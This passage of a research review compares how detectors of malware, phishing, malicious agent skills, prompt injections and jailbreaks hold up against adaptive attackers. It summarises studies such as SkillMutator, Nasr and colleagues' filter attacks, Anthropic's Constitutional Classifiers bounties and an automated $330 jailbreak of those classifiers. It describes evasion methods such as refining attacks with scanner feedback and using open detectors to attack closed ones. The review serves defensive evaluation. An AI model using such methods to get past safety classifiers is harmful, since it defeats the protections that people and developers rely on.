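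*Digital Camouflage* (Böke and Torka, 2025) tested three commercial language models on 40 C functions, 20 with a known security flaw and 20 without. None of the functions is malware, although the paper presents the work as a test of malware detection. A security flaw is a mistake that an attacker could exploit, and recognising one is a different task from recognising malicious intent.

An automatic tool obfuscated each function during compilation, when a program is translated into machine code. The tool is designed to preserve what the code does, and it did not use the models' verdicts. Each model judged every function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

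| Model | Flawed functions flagged, of 20: before | After | Safe functions flagged, of 20: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 16 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 16 | 8 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 18 | 8 | 14 |

After obfuscation, recall went from 85% to 80% for ChatGPT-4o, from 75% to 80% for Gemini and from 70% to 90% for Claude. With 20 functions in each group, changes of this size could easily be chance. The false-positive rate rose much more, from 35% to 70% across the three models. These figures suggest that obfuscation led the models to flag most functions, including benign ones. Recall alone would not have shown this problem.

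The paper's text, however, suggests the opposite. It concludes that obfuscation led the models to label flawed functions as safe, and it says the 18 functions Claude classified correctly were benign. If the published results have the two classes swapped, combined recall fell from 65% to 30%. Either way, accuracy fell from 71% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. The models clearly became worse at telling the two groups apart, but it is uncertain whether they missed more flaws or raised more false alarms.

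It is also uncertain how much of the loss came from the obfuscation. The models read the altered functions in a low-level language that the compiler produces on the way to machine code, and some of the loss may come from that unfamiliar language. The published results don't give separate scores for functions that were compiled normally.

Böke and Torka included no signature tool or trained classifier, so their results can't show which family's detection would suffer least. The npm comparison by Guo and colleagues included every family but used packages as their authors had published them, so it can't rank the families on altered malware either. Such a ranking would require applying the same alteration to a set of working malicious programs and to harmless ones, then testing a detector from each family on them. The ranking matters in practice because obfuscation of this kind also occurs in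 real malware.

### Whether the altered items still do harm

If a rewritten email no longer deceives anyone, the detector hasn't failed by letting it through. None of the rewriting tests above measured whether recipients would still fall for the emails. Josten and Weis come closest. They told the model to keep all links and compared each email's meaning before and after rewriting with an automatic similarity score, which averaged about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. That score doesn't measure whether the email still works as a scam. Afane and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to keep each email's request but report no check that it did.

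The results of Chen and colleagues may exaggerate the fall in recall, because some of the rewritten emails counted as successful attacks may no longer have asked for anything dangerous. After free rewriting, explicit requests of the kind that phishing depends on were 31 to 39 percentage points less common among the emails that two leading detectors missed than among those they caught. The survey takes this as evidence that the detectors rely on surface cues, since the rewriting was supposed to preserve each email's purpose.

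### Recognising machine-written text

If a test rewrites only the malicious items, a detector that flagged all machine-written text would look perfectly robust. It would also flag the ordinary emails that many people now write with language models, but the test would record no extra false alarms. Afane and colleagues' results have this limitation, because the false-positive rates in their test could not change.

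The problem is more serious when researchers train detectors on rewritten emails. Afane and colleagues did this as a remedy, and one classifier's accuracy on rewritten phishing rose from about 82% to 94%. But the test contained only rewritten phishing, so the classifier could have improved just by learning GPT-4o's style. Training data can encourage this when most of the machine-written emails are phishing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a collection whose machine-written part has 41,333 phishing emails and 6,242 legitimate ones. Flagging every email in that part would catch all the phishing with a precision of 87%.

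A detector that catches most machine-written phishing can also flag many harmless emails. When DeepSeek wrote the emails in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, XGBoost, a classifier that measures writing style, caught 87.8% of the phishing, while SecureNet caught 7.4%. Both had a correlation coefficient of about 0.20 on the same emails, so XGBoost must have flagged far more of the harmless ones.

Obfuscated code raises the same question, since developers of harmless software also obfuscate their programs to protect them from copying. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) reports that language models identified obfuscated apps accurately, including where existing tools did poorly. A model that treats obfuscation as a warning sign would keep its recall on altered malware but flag more harmless programs, which is the pattern in Böke and Torka's results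 as published.

The test by Toth and colleagues is the best check for emails, because a model had rewritten the legitimate emails as well as the phishing ones. Six out of every seven emails in the set were machine-written. Given only the subject and body, Qwen flagged just 29 valid emails as phishing, so it was not treating machine-written text as a sign of phishing.

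## Attackers who adapt to detectors of malicious code and phishing

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), scanners that use a language model had F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.94 on unaltered agent skills, compared with 0.14 to 0.77 for static scanners. It is less clear whether they keep this lead when attackers adapt, because most tests give the attacker feedback from only some of the detectors.

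Montaruli and colleagues tested detectors of malicious software packages on a set that apparently consists of packages they had altered. GuardDog caught 1% at a false-positive rate of 1%, no better than flagging packages at random. The best detector, a trained classifier, caught 24.3%. Adding altered packages to the training data made that classifier considerably more robust without reducing its performance on unaltered packages.

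### Agent skills refined with scanner feedback

*SkillMutator* (Kim, Song and Shin, 2026) tested scanners on skills that do harm through a combination of instructions and scripts. Three OpenAI models of different strength turned 17 official Anthropic skills into malicious ones, with up to five attempts per attack. After each attempt, the attacking model received the findings of three scanners: the rule-based skill-security-scan, Snyk's commercial Agent Scan and a language model. It also had skill-security-scan's full list of rules.

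The table shows the share of finished attacks that each scanner detected.

| Scanner | Family | GPT-4o-mini's attacks (48) | GPT-5.4-mini's attacks (63) | GPT-5.4's attacks (76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-security-scan | Rules | 2.1% | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Commercial static analysis | 16.7% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| SkillScan | Commercial rules | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 35.4% | 9.5% | 23.7% |
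| GPT-5.4-mini | Language model | 79.2% | 71.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Language model | 89.6% | 88.9% | 86.8% |

Most of these attacks seem to fall outside what the conventional scanners' rules look for, and this probably hurt the scanners more than giving the attacker feedback did. SkillScan gave the attacker no feedback and still caught the fewest attacks. The other two caught under 20% in most rounds, with no steady decline from round to round. These results also support the earlier suspicion that the 72% recall of Cisco's rules on mixed attacks in *MalSkillBench* overstates how well those rules work. Knowing one scanner's rules may also have helped the attacker evade the others, since such lists overlap.

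Feedback did reduce the language models' detection rates somewhat. In the set of attacks that GPT-5.4 produced, detection fell from 92.1% to 85.5% after the first refinement. That is a net difference of 5 attacks out of 76, which could be chance, and detection did not keep falling in later rounds. The scanner was apparently also GPT-5.4, so it was tested on its own attacks. Detection by the weaker models fell more after one refinement, from 84.1% to 73.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 41.3% to 27.1% for GPT-4o-mini, apparently also on their own attacks.

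An attacker who had to evade only one scanner could probably do better than these figures suggest. The attacking model had to evade three at once, and the test used its latest valid version of each attack. An attacker targeting only GPT-5.4 could have kept any earlier version that got past it. But the test did not measure whether an agent would carry out the finished attacks, so some that got past the scanners may have been harmless in practice. A few of the 13 attack categories are also mild, such as inserting advertising or making code needlessly poor.

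### Is it the scanner's strength or the attacker's?

Kim and colleagues argue that only a scanner about as capable as the attacking model reliably catches its attacks.

The results support the scanner's half of this claim well. On every set, GPT-5.4 detected more than GPT-5.4-mini, which in turn detected far more than GPT-4o-mini. The evidence for the attacker's half is weaker, because GPT-5.4's attacks should have been the hardest to detect, but both of the smaller scanners found GPT-5.4-mini's harder. GPT-5.4 detected about the same share of all three sets. It detected 66 of 76 in the last set, so its true rate there could be anywhere from about 77% to 93%, and differences of two or three points mean little.

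The attacking models also sometimes refused to continue, GPT-5.4-mini in 43% of its final rounds and GPT-5.4 in 9%. In those cases the test used the last valid version. The results therefore partly reflect how often each model refused, and an attacker using a model without such refusals might succeed more often.

Besides general capability, training on one attacker's work can help a scanner. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, detected 17.1% of GPT-5.4's attacks. Kim and colleagues then trained it on 1,219 attacks that GPT-5.4 had made from other skills, after which it detected 88.2%, one more attack than GPT-5.4 itself detected. Familiarity with the attacker's style evidently made up for a large difference in capability. But the attacker got no feedback from the trained scanner, so under the grades used here, the 88.2% counts as a result on items altered without feedback. An attacker who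 could query the scanner might find weaknesses that the training examples did not cover.

### Detection without a false-positive rate

The GPT scanners' detection rates come without false-positive rates. Each scanner produced a report of risks, and a separate GPT-5.4 judge decided whether the report described the inserted attack. The scanners also listed risks in all 17 original skills, with averages of 6.4 to 9.6 per skill, so a user who blocked every skill with a reported risk would have blocked all 17.

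Kim and colleagues argue that these findings are genuine, since official skills do things that an attacker could exploit, such as loading code from outside servers. That is a fair point, but it doesn't help a user decide what to install, because someone who has never seen the original skill can't tell which of ten listed risks is the planted one. The 86.8% is best read as the share of attacks that GPT-5.4 mentioned. It falls to 81.6% when Claude Opus 4.7 is the judge instead.

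The conventional scanners flagged the original skills less often. skill-security-scan reported something in 9 of the 17, SkillScan in 5 and Snyk's scanner in 4. For skill-security-scan and Snyk's scanner, only findings absent from the original skill counted as detections.

Kim and colleagues measured false alarms for their trained scanner on skills from ClawHub. It flagged 8 of 100 skills the registry had labelled clean and 73 of 100 it had labelled suspicious. Nobody had refined those skills against a scanner, so the 8% and the 88.2% come from different tests.

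### Real malicious skills in altered form

In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with skills that were already malicious. Their attacker could read each scanner's rules and prompts and rescan a skill after every change. They made two altered versions of the skills, one tuned to a particular scanner and a more general one aimed at scanners that read a skill without running it.

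The tuned alteration got more than 80% of previously flagged skills past five of six mostly rule-based scanners, and 68% past the sixth. The general alteration got at least 96% past each of the six. Ji and colleagues also used a sample of 100 skills to test two scanners, Nova and Cisco's, that additionally have a language model judge the skill. The general alteration got over 90% past each, and the tuned one got 96% past Cisco's. Each percentage covers only skills that the scanner had flagged before they were altered. For Cisco's scanner, that was at most 44 skills, because it had raised no more than 44 serious findings.

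The researchers also used the two altered versions in a wider comparison, on 622 malicious skills from registries. The comparison included their own runtime auditor, SkillDetonate, and an agent running on a DeepSeek model, which they simply asked whether each skill was malicious. They measured false-positive rates on a separate collection, with 50 harmless skills in each form.

| Detector | Recall, original | Recall, tuned alteration | Recall, general alteration | False positives, original | False positives, tuned | False positives, general |
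|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Prompted agent | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 0% | 4% | 38% |
| Runtime auditor | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 2% | 4% | 0% |

The first alteration was tuned to Cisco's scanner, so the scanner's 10.1% is its recall against an adaptive attacker, while the agent's 79.4% is its recall on skills that nobody had adapted to it. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't establish that a language model holds up better than rules when attackers adapt.

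Cisco's scanner, too, probably used a language model as well as rules. Ji and colleagues call it "static", but they use that word for any scanner that doesn't run the skill, and they report that it used 5,600 tokens per skill. Its 98.6% is also close to the 98.2% that *MalSkillBench* recorded on nearly the same skills with the scanner's language model switched on. The collapse is therefore better evidence about one product under a targeted attack than about signatures in general.

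The general alteration is a somewhat fairer comparison, since it was not tuned to Cisco's scanner or to the agent. Cisco's scanner again lost almost all of its recall. The agent lost about a third of its recall, and its false-positive rate rose from 0% to 38%, which suggests that it treated the alteration itself as suspicious. After the alteration, the agent flagged 79% of the malicious skills that came from the same collection as the harmless ones. Cisco's scanner flagged 24% of those malicious skills and 30% of the altered harmless ones, so it could no longer tell the two apart.

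### A detector that runs the skill

SkillDetonate has an agent use the skill in an isolated environment and monitors the results. It raises an alarm if, for example, data from a sensitive file goes to an unapproved server or the skill writes to places it should not. Changes to a skill's text and files should have little effect on detection as long as the harm still occurs, and SkillDetonate's recall stayed between 84% and 91%.

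The auditor's detections also indicate that most of the altered skills still did harm when run, because the auditor reacts to harmful behaviour and raised almost no false alarms. The rewriting studies on phishing had no comparable check.

The test favoured the auditor in some respects. Ji and colleagues kept only skills whose harm they could reproduce in a single Linux environment, which left out 81 of the 703 in the source collection. If those 81 count as missed, recall on the original skills drops from 88% to about 78%. The team also designed the auditor to handle both alterations. Without one of its components, its recall on the general alteration in the separate benchmark fell from 95% to 30%. The auditor also caught 89% of skills changed by a third alteration, which other researchers had developed, so its robustness is not limited to the team's own attacks.

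No attacker in the study adapted to the auditor. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a skill could be made to behave differently when someone is watching, a familiar problem with ordinary malware, but the auditor's recall against such skills is unknown. In most of the cases the auditor missed, the agent read a malicious instruction but didn't follow it, so there was no harm to observe. In others, the attack needed a server or an account that the test environment lacked. The auditor took 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner.

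### Language models that look for vulnerable code

The clearest measurement of how much feedback helps attackers comes from *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), which studied language models on a related task, reviewing new code for security flaws. In its scenario, the attacker deliberately contributes code with a flaw and wants the reviewer to pass it. The attacker sees the verdict and the reviewer's written explanation, and can query a private copy of the reviewer without anyone noticing.

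The test set has 125 functions, all with a real flaw of the same type. The attacker could try ten versions of each function at first and ten more in each of five rounds of refinement, up to 60 in all. For comparison, Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tried one fixed alteration once on each function, without feedback. The success rates cover only functions that the detector had flagged before the attack, while the recall figures, calculated from the published counts, cover all 125.

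| Detector | Underlying model | Recall before | Success, fixed alteration | Success, adaptive attacker | Recall after adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3 4B | 92% | 10.5% | 97.4% | 2% |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 6.3% | 91.2% | 8% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 2.6% | 95.5% | 4% |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 84% | 17.3% | 100% | 0% |

A developer who tested only the fixed alteration would have concluded that these detectors were fairly robust. Refinement explains only part of the difference, because the adaptive attacker also had many more tries. Its first ten versions, which already drew on the detector's explanation of the unaltered code, succeeded on 43% to 100% of flagged functions, depending on the detector. The five refinements raised the lowest figure to 91%. On a second type of flaw, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 73% of the functions flagged by Vul-RAG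 and at least 95% of those flagged by each of the other three detectors.

These results don't show that conventional tools would do better overall. The attack leaves the compiled program unchanged, so a static-analysis tool that analyzes only what the program does should produce the same result as before. Wu and Nita-Rotaru make this point but report no tests of such a tool, and an attacker who targeted one would presumably choose a different attack. The detectors also ran on small or dated models, while the attacker used a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. If Kim and colleagues are right about relative capability, stronger detectors would have resisted the attack better.

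The same study tested its defences against attacks of different strength, a difference that is easy to miss. With an extra instruction meant to protect the detector, attacks still succeeded at least 94% of the time against three of the four detectors, and 42% of the time against Vul-RAG. Having a separate model screen the submission first seemed to work far better, and less than 3% of attacks got through. But the attacker could refine its attempts against the extra instruction, whereas the screen faced only attacks made before it was in place.

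### Phishing filters that the attacker can query

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave the same attacker the same number of tries against two detectors, GPT-6 Astra and Jev. Jev is a model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for fixed questions instead of written answers. With no attack, GPT-6 Astra caught 64 of 100 phishing emails and Jev caught 62, and neither flagged any of the legitimate emails.

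With up to eight queries per email, the attacker then got 13 to 20 of 50 emails past GPT-6 Astra and 6 or 7 of 50 past Jev, depending on the version of the test. If each detector had already flagged the 50 emails it was tested on, as in the paper's other searches, recall would fall to at most 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 56% for Jev. The smallest gap between the detectors, 13 emails against 7, could be due to chance.

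Li and colleagues caution that the comparison favours Jev, because the attacker chose from nine alterations written mainly with language models in mind. A fixed alteration outside that pool got 29% of flagged emails past Jev, about twice the success rate of the adaptive search, so an adaptive attack is not necessarily a severe test.

Random variation may also account for some of GPT-6 Astra's losses. It changed its verdict on 4% of repeated, unaltered emails, while Jev never did. If every submission had an independent 4% chance of passing, 14 of 50 flagged emails would get through at least once in eight tries without any alteration. The real number is probably lower, since a few borderline emails are likely to account for most of the changed verdicts. But the searches may have concentrated on such emails, and resubmitting each one unaltered eight times would have shown how many got through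 by chance.

Kulal and colleagues tested five trained classifiers against a much more persistent attacker, which used on average between 108 and 259 queries per email. On a set of about 500 short emails, the attacks succeeded on 44% to 91% of those the classifiers had originally got right. A text-cleaning step then corrected between 87% and 94% of these errors for four of the classifiers and 44% for the fifth. The attacks were apparently made before this step was added, so it may do less well against an attacker who can query the classifier with the cleaning in place.

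These success rates are higher than those against GPT-6 Astra and Jev, but the attacker also had at least 13 times as many queries, so the difference isn't evidence that trained classifiers are weaker.

Neither study includes a conventional mail filter. *PiMRef* argues that the rules in RSpamd and SpamAssassin would be trivial to circumvent because they depend on an email's technical features, not on what it claims. None of the phishing studies discussed here tests the same attacker adapting separately to a signature-based filter and to a language model, so they can't show which one's detection rate would fall more.

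### What an equal-effort test would hold constant

The tests on agent skills come closest to a fair comparison, since both teams gave an attacker feedback from rules and from language models, but their results differ. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 still detected most attacks while the rules detected few. In Ji and colleagues' test, scanners with a language model lost over 90% of their earlier detections, nearly as large a share as the rule-based ones. The difference could come from the attacker, who had five attempts in one test and close knowledge of each scanner in the other. It could equally be due to the scoring, as GPT-5.4 got credit for naming an attack anywhere in its report, while Nova and Cisco's scanner had to report a serious finding.

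An equal-effort test would start from one set of harmful items and run a separate attack on each detector. The same person or model would carry out every attack and be equally willing to keep trying. If the attacker used a prepared set of alterations, that set would have to include some suited to each type of detector.

Attackers' knowledge of the detector and the feedback they get from it are harder to equalise. A signature tool can report which rule fired, and a language model can give a long explanation of its decision. One solution is to run the test twice, first with only the verdict as feedback and then with everything the detector normally reveals. The difference may be small. In Li and colleagues' parallel searches on harmful requests, showing the attacker Jev's probabilities as well as its decision raised successes only from 4 to 5 out of 50.

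Tests should also allow the same number of tries against each detector and report success after each one, so that readers can compare detectors at any number of tries. They should report the attacker's effort separately, because some detectors take more work per try. One of Li and colleagues' searches took about 200 seconds against Jev and 1,600 against GPT-6 Astra. An attacker can query an open-source signature scanner on a private computer with almost no effort, and the defender never sees the failed attempts. If a language model runs only on the defender's servers, the attacker may get just a few tries before somebody notices.

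Researchers should set thresholds so that every detector has the same false-positive rate before the attack, then measure that rate again on harmless items altered in the same way as the malicious ones. Ji and colleagues took the second measurement, which is how they found the agent's 38% false-positive rate.

An attack would count as a success if the altered item passed the detector and still did harm. The success rate would be calculated over all the harmful items at the start, with those the detector missed even before alteration reported separately. For software and skills, running the item can show whether it still does harm. A phishing email has to deceive a person, so checking one would need human readers. Some items would also be submitted the same number of times without alteration, to show how many get past each detector by chance.

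## Attackers who adapt to jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors

In the tests on malicious code and phishing, attackers averaged at most a few hundred tries per item. Researchers have attacked detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections much more heavily, using hundreds of human testers in some studies and hundreds of thousands of automated queries in another. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act for the attacker instead of its user.

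Most published detectors failed quickly. A few systems withstood thousands of hours of testing before someone broke them, and researchers disagree about how useful that delay is.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

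Four of the 12 defenses are filters, which screen text separately from the model they protect. PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Meta's PromptGuard are classifiers built on BERT, while Google's Model Armor is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. An automated attacker had up to 800 tries per scenario and saw the detector's verdict and confidence score after each one. An attack succeeded only if it got past the detector and the agent carried out the attacker's task.

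The table gives the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median number of tries excludes scenarios in which the attacker never succeeded.

| Detector | Success, ready-made attack | Success, adaptive attack | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
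| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard shows the effect of adaptation most clearly, stopping every ready-made attack but only 29% of the adaptive ones. PromptGuard and Model Armor stopped very few ready-made attacks, so their detection rates had little room to fall. PIGuard was also the hardest filter to beat, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a filter, so some of its resistance may come from blocking so much. Nasr and colleagues likewise doubt that the filters would keep their limited robustness if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate.

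The results also depend on the agent. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a filter, 49% with PIGuard, 56% with Model Armor, 75% with PromptGuard and 81% with Protect AI. The Protect AI figure excludes some tasks that its filter made impossible, so the increase from 75% to 81% doesn't show that the filter helped the attacker. There is also no sign that the filter hindered the attacker.

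These rates count a scenario as a success if any attempt at it worked. Success rates per attempt were much lower in a public competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. With Protect AI's filter, between 0.0% and 32.5% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model behind the agent. Participants still eventually beat every challenge.

People and the automated attacker attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the automated attacker had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attacker. The people could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but, unlike the automated attacker,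 did not know that a defence might be present.

### Other adaptive tests

Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates above 50%. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that an attacker with full knowledge of existing jailbreak detectors reduced the detectors' recall to nearly zero. Harmless prompts that looked malicious also raised the false-positive rate.

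*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested a detector called BrowseSafe-Guard by running the same automated attack on 1,024 web-browsing tasks with and without it. The detector blocked 94.5% of the original injection pages. But when the attacker had up to 64 attempts per task, the detector reduced the attack's success rate by only about 9 percentage points, from 93.6% to 84.2%. In 848 of the 862 attacks that succeeded with the detector in place, it had let the page through.

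*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a detector with a 10% better score on a fixed benchmark is usually no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. That may be too strong, because in Nasr and colleagues' test, the filter that did best against ready-made attacks, PIGuard, also did best against adaptive ones. But the test covered only four filters, which is too few to establish a pattern, and PIGuard could have done best in both cases because it blocks so much.

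One recent defence has a better record, but only in its developers' own tests. *GuardrailAgent* reports finding no reliable way to manipulate its input detector, and reports that overall detection improved when an attacker adapted its prompts. That improvement suggests the attack was weak, because the attacker was trying to evade one component of the system and its changes apparently made the prompts easier for another component to catch. An attacker who tested prompts against the system's final verdict could have kept the originals whenever the changes made them easier to catch, so detection would not have improved.

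### Six guardrails, one of them commercial

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors on 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. Five are models that anyone can download. The sixth, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, is a commercial service that returns only a verdict.

The researchers first applied 12 fixed alterations without feedback. They then ran eight automated attacks that used each detector's responses to refine the prompts. The table shows the average share of altered prompts that each detector classified as harmless.

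| Detector | Injections, fixed alterations | Injections, with feedback | Jailbreaks, fixed alterations | Jailbreaks, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 63% | 60% | 13% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 95% | 51% | 24% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | 68% | not tested | not tested |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70% | 3% | 73% | 13% |
| Vijil | 88% | 15% | 92% | 36% |
| NeMo Guard | not tested | not tested | 73% | 65% |

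The averages range from 3% to 95%, and the most effective fixed alteration got every prompt past every detector. The kind of alteration often mattered more than whether the attacker had feedback. Azure, for example, missed 10% of the jailbreaks before they were altered. Attacks with feedback raised that by only about 3 percentage points, while the fixed alterations raised it by about 50. As in the phishing test of Jev, an adaptive attack can be weaker than a fixed one if it searches among the wrong changes.

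Altering the injections also explains only part of the evasion of prompt-injection detectors. Azure missed 41% of unaltered injections and the first Protect AI model missed 62%, apparently on a somewhat larger set. Meta's Prompt Guard looks strong in the second column, but Hackett and colleagues did not measure false positives, and it flagged every harmless request in the test by Xin and colleagues.

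An attacker can use an open detector to improve attacks on a closed one. Hackett and colleagues repeated the attacks on Azure, but used confidence scores from the second Protect AI model to guide the changes. Average success on prompt injections rose from about 64% to 70%, and seven of the eight attacks improved. Average success on jailbreaks rose from 13.0% to 14.6%, or little more than one extra prompt out of 78. Most of the success on Azure therefore did not depend on the open model.

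Hackett and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector classified the prompt as harmless. They did some checks that the altered prompts still worked, but acknowledge that a more rigorous analysis is needed. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with those of Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks also had to make the agent act.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest evidence that a detector can make attacks much harder comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to screen both the prompts to a Claude model and its answers. The training examples came from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, single approaches that get detailed answers to most or all harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

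The team tested a prototype by offering outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, although the total could be anywhere from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes, but no reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One had seemed to, but the team found that a software error was releasing text after the classifier had flagged it.

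This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company could have deployed it. In a blog post, Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, since an attack that gets answers to only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail level. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, partly because long answers could earn points without being specific.

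A second version of the classifiers reduced the refusals. It cut the success rate of a fixed set of generated jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The set included only attacks that worked on a model without safety training. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, and increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry.

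The 4.4% was measured on attacks that nobody had tuned to the new version, but a public trial soon tested the classifiers against people who could adapt. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody got answers to all eight. Over the next two days four participants did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case of one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. An automatic grader told participants whether the answers they got were good enough, which is feedback a real attacker would not have. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the trial.

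### The later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares an implementation of the earlier design with three successors. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with its prompt. The two-stage system adds a first check that uses little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the newest version, the first check reads the internal signals of the Claude model it protects, which takes almost no extra compute.

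The table shows the results of paid attempts to break each system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
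| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Newest | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in computation is large and certain, but the gain in robustness is less certain because successful attacks were rare. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The newest system may therefore be no more robust than the earlier one. Anthropic also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions between campaigns, which makes the two systems harder to compare.

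Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

### An automated attack for $330

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since shown that an attacker can automate most of this effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on the classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5, in November 2025, and on the classifier that screens prompts to GPT-5. The only feedback the attack program received from each query was whether the system had flagged it.

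The attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries and cost $330, while the one on OpenAI's took 800,000 queries and cost $210. Davies and colleagues believe theirs is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic knows of no earlier automated black-box attack that did so.

To succeed in this test, an attack had to obtain harmful information about biology as well as avoid a flag. A simple jailbreak written by a person got past the models' own refusals. On questions that the program had not trained on, the average score for detail rose from 0% to 25.5% on Anthropic's system, and to 68% when the researchers also made some effort to get fuller answers. On OpenAI's system it rose from 0% to 75.6%. These averages leave out empty answers, and the two companies' systems faced different questions, so the scores don't show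 which classifier is better.

The $330 also understates the real cost. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method, and they withheld details that others would need to repeat it. Their queries raised a very large number of flags, but the companies had agreed not to ban their accounts. Anthropic began testing the newest version of its classifiers on live traffic only in December, so the attack does not directly measure that version's robustness.

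### What delay is worth

Nasr and colleagues do not consider how much work an attack takes, and argue that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. The history of Constitutional Classifiers gives this position some support. It took 339 people about 3,700 hours to produce one clear universal jailbreak, but nine months later a program could find one for a few hundred dollars. The effort needed for the first success is also a poor guide to the effort needed for the next. Davies and colleagues' program tuned its attack on a single question and then used it on others, and anyone who obtained a finished attack could reuse it until the company fixed the weakness.

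Because no detector is perfect, developers can compare detectors better by how much effort a successful attack takes than by whether one exists. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time rose from minutes to several hours. Many attackers lack the skill or patience to spend several hours on an attack. Even Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

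Detectors that attackers can beat also differ in how much effort that takes, and calling them all "broken" hides the difference. The filters in Nasr and colleagues' test raised the median number of tries from 13 to between 21 and 46. The attack on Constitutional Classifiers took more than 10,000 times as many tries. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the attacker in Nasr and colleagues' test saw confidence scores and had to beat one scenario at a time, while the attacker of Constitutional Classifiers saw only whether the system had flagged a query and wanted an attack that worked on many questions. But this difference in method is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

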